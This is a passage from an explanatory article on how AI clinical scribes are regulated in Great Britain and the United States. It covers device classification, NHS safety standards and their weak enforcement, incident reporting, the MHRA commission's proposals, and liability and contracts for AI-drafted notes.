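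An inferred dose is harder to fit within the exclusion for software that advises professionals. Doctors prescribe hydroxyzine at several doses, so it is hard to argue that the one the software fills in was the only appropriate choice. The doctor also can't review the basis for "three times a day" if the screen doesn't show that it came from a list of favorites. A supplier that labelled each inferred field with its source would make the order safer to sign and would have a better claim to the exclusion. Even then, the exclusion covers only advice to a professional. Utah's waiver of its own licensing rules doesn't settle the federal status of software that acts without a professional.

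The table below compares the four outputs. The American column and the British entry for the prescription are interpretations of general rules, not official decisions about AI scribes.

| Output | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summary for a clinician to review | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggested diagnosis | Device | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
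| Prescription with an inferred dose | Probably a device | Unclear, especially if the source of the dose is hidden |

A separate set of federal rules governs what record systems must disclose about the software inside them. The OECD entry on the Oakland clinicians' complaints also mentions proposals by President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to relax safeguards and transparency requirements. The main proposal, a December 2025 draft rule known as HTI-5, would end a requirement for certified record systems to give users information about how predictive decision tools were developed and tested. It was still a draft in May 2026. The requirement covers tools that support decisions, so it never guaranteed hospitals an error rate for notes. Ending it would matter more to a hospital buying software that also proposes treatment.

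### What England requires of every scribe

Health software in England, including a scribe that isn't a medical device, must meet two mandatory safety standards before an NHS hospital or practice can use it. DCB0129 covers the supplier, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the software is safe enough to release.

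NHS England's guidance on applying these standards to scribes is now in its third version, revised to match the MHRA's guidance. NHS England advises organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, audit their notes and collect their own monitoring data independently of the supplier. They can run a pilot for up to four months, but not to avoid the rules. It also advises them to review whether each new function makes the product a medical device.

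That last task isn't simple with a language model, because a user can change what the product does by typing an instruction. A doctor who asks a summarising scribe what they might have missed could get a list of possible diagnoses, even though the product isn't registered to suggest them. NHS England requires suppliers on its register to build in safeguards against this.

Suppliers certify themselves for the register, called the Ambient Voice Technology Supplier Registry. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any supplier. The law firm Bird & Bird writes in *Ambient Scribing in the NHS* that a supplier will generally need device registration to be listed, but version 3 of the guidance calls for registration only "as applicable". A hospital therefore can't infer from a listing that a scribe is a registered device, or that anyone outside the company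 has measured its errors.

Clinicians had even less information before the registry existed. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a November 2025 web search that found 118 products marketed as AI scribes for healthcare. Only nine claimed to be Class I devices, and the researchers could definitively find just six of those on the MHRA's public register. Most products had a data protection statement, but supporting evidence was rare.

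The other 109 were not necessarily breaking the law, because only 46 products were clearly available in the UK or the NHS, and the later MHRA guidance doesn't require a scribe that only summarises to be registered. The three missing registrations are more concerning. They may have been under another company name, but a doctor checking the claim would not have found them either.

### Rules that nobody enforces

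The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England independently of the NHS, has examined how well this system works for older software, the programs that hospitals use to prescribe drugs and record the doses given. In its May 2026 report, *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, HSSIB found no national oversight or enforcement of the mandatory safety standards for either suppliers or hospitals. Suppliers assess their own compliance. Hospitals have to work out whether a supplier has interpreted the device rules correctly, but some lack the staff and expertise to do so. Clinical safety officers may not have enough time for the job.

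HSSIB recommended that the MHRA clarify when prescribing software counts as a medical device. Some functions, such as complex dose calculations and drug interaction warnings, may already qualify. HSSIB also called for minimum national safety requirements, outside checks on compliance, more support for hospitals, and inspections that cover the standard for organisations.

If an AI scribe infers a dose and sends the order to the hospital's prescribing system, the order passes between two products, each with a supplier that vouches for its safety. Each supplier might reasonably expect the other's software, or the doctor, to catch a mistake.

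HSSIB announced an investigation into AI scribes on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that ways of reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. The investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, and who believes they are accountable for safety. They are concentrating on acute hospital care for adults, so general practice, where many scribes are used, is outside the main inquiry.

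The reporting figures support HSSIB's concern. Patients and staff can report device problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, found that the scheme had received five reports about scribes in the year to early May. The problems reported included incorrect information, failures to save files and concerns about consent. Five reports give almost no indication of how often scribes go wrong, given how widely the NHS already uses them.

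Part of the explanation was that the Yellow Card website recognised only three of the 23 suppliers then registered with NHS England when HSJ looked them up. The MHRA said people could have used a different form. It added the other 20 suppliers after HSJ asked about them.

### What the national commission proposed

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. It published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. The government has not yet published its response, so none of the proposals is in force.

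The commission's main idea is staged authorisation, which the agency's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and be used more widely once it had performed safely with real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a public way to look up safety problems with a particular product, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Those powers would include fines, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

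Supervision would loosen as cases accumulate, as it does in Utah's prescription pilot. Staged authorisation would need passing scores, which Doctronic's agreement lacks, and enough cases to detect uncommon errors.

Most of these proposals concern medical devices, so they would not apply to a scribe that only summarises, but two others might. The commission wants a clearer definition of which software is a device. It also found that regulators have a limited understanding of the risks of self-declared Class I products, and it suggests that some of these products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them. How the government handles those two points will probably matter more for scribes than the L-plates.

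### Should scribes count as devices?

Many doctors disliked the MHRA's decision to leave summarising scribes outside medical device law. The Royal College of Physicians objects that it puts the burden on individual clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products may face different rules depending on how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that the system relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Next Web points to a commercial incentive, since a company that presents its scribe as a passive transcriber avoids a regulatory process that a competitor's "clinical assistant" has to go through.

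The MHRA reasons that a document can be useful in making a diagnosis without being a diagnostic tool, and gives as examples a digital copy of a medical textbook and a summary of a meeting between specialists. The textbook is a poor comparison because anyone can check a digital copy against the printed page, while a later reader of Ruth's note usually has nothing to check it against. The meeting summary is closer, but the specialists were at the meeting and could correct the summary, whereas Ruth's next doctor wasn't present for what the note records.

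There are practical arguments on the MHRA's side too. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity of the guidance. Suppliers and hospitals need to know which rules apply, though clear rules can still be too weak. A better argument is that classifying scribes as medical devices might achieve little before they are sold. Many would presumably be Class I, so their makers would declare their own compliance and no outside body would have to test the notes. Device rules can also slow repairs. The commission found that the present framework doesn't easily allow the frequent updates that AI models need, and a supplier whose template omits the diagnosis should be able to fix it quickly.

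Regulating a scribe as a medical device would help mostly after sale. According to MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a device maker must run a surveillance system, investigate and report serious incidents, correct faults, warn affected customers, and report significant increases in less serious incidents. If an update made a scribe omit the word "no" more often, the last of these duties could reveal the problem, provided that users reported the errors. If a scribe isn't a device, hospitals can still report incidents through the NHS's system, but the supplier has no equivalent duty under device law.

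There is therefore a stronger case for making every scribe supplier monitor and report errors than for certifying every scribe in advance. The NHS could impose these duties through its registry without classifying the products as medical devices. But HSSIB found that nobody enforced the mandatory standards for prescribing software, so someone would have to check that suppliers comply with the new duties.

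### Who answers for an error

Suppose a hospital doctor in England signs an AI-drafted note with the wrong dose, a colleague relies on it, and the patient is harmed. The patient can't sue the software, because AI has no legal personality, but could sue the doctor, the hospital or the supplier. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law would treat such claims. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies that statement to medicine.

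A doctor is liable only if negligent. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did. A later case, Bolitho, added that the supporting doctors' opinion must withstand logical analysis. According to Clyde & Co, doctors are at risk if they don't oversee the output properly or don't understand the tool well enough to use it with reasonable care.

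The test is awkward to apply to sign-off. A doctor who skimmed the draft could call colleagues to testify that everyone skims, and the patient's lawyer could answer that a practice can be common without being logical. The advice to doctors is stricter than either position. Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools could be a gamechanger* (2026), from an organisation that defends doctors in such claims, tells them they are responsible for notes that accurately reflect the consultation and "do not omit potentially relevant information". Many careful doctors will at some point fall short of that standard, given how many errors clinicians missed in the experiments on review.

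A patient harmed by an AI system's error would probably bring a claim against the hospital. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, and an NHS trust also has a duty of care that it cannot hand over to anyone else, including a software company. NHS Resolution, which indemnifies NHS organisations, considers claims against them far more likely than claims against developers. Its cover extends to staff who use an unapproved AI tool when treating NHS patients, but not to the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

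The hospital could then try to recover the money from the supplier, either under its contract or through the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one liable party claim a share from another. A patient would find it harder to claim directly from the supplier. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims over defective products without proof of negligence, but software that isn't part of a physical object does not clearly meet its definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggest that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product but a chatbot might not, in which case most scribes would not count either.

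If the doctor checked the note reasonably and the error was one that a reasonable check would miss, the claim against the doctor fails, and the patient may have no product claim either. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should cover software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

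Patients must also prove that the error caused the harm, by showing what would probably have happened with proper care. If the audio and transcript are gone, patients may be unable to show that they stated the right dose, or that the doctor could have noticed the mistake.

The Taskforce also raises the opposite possibility, that a professional could be negligent for not using AI, such as a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. This argument is weak for AI scribes at present because nobody has shown that signed AI notes are more accurate than notes doctors write themselves.

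It is uncertain how courts will decide these questions. NHS Resolution states that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI, and NHS England calls liability "largely uncharted". The Taskforce's statement is guidance, not a ruling. In the United States, malpractice law varies by state, but there too the clinician who signed the note or order and the clinician's employer are the obvious first defendants.

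### What a contract can settle

Because courts have settled so little, the contract between hospital and supplier largely determines each side's responsibilities. In a joint letter to hospital leaders, NHS England and the MHRA ask them to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and control changes in what the product does, including when the supplier updates the AI model. NHS Resolution recommends that the supplier hold enough indemnity cover to pay a claim, and that the hospital record which version was in use at any time.

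Contracts need a separate clause on responsibility for templates. Hospitals often design their own templates, and if a heading prompts the software to record an examination that never happened, either the hospital or the vendor could be at fault. Hospitals should also refuse terms that stop them from publishing error rates by product, like those that bound the Veterans Health Administration's researchers.

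A contract between a hospital and a supplier doesn't directly protect the doctor who signs an AI draft. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in software they don't control. She was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Her organisation argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control the risk. By that test, the supplier would be responsible for a model update that starts recording options as decisions, and the hospital for a clinic schedule that leaves doctors 40 seconds to read a note. The doctor would still be responsible for signing a draft without reading it.
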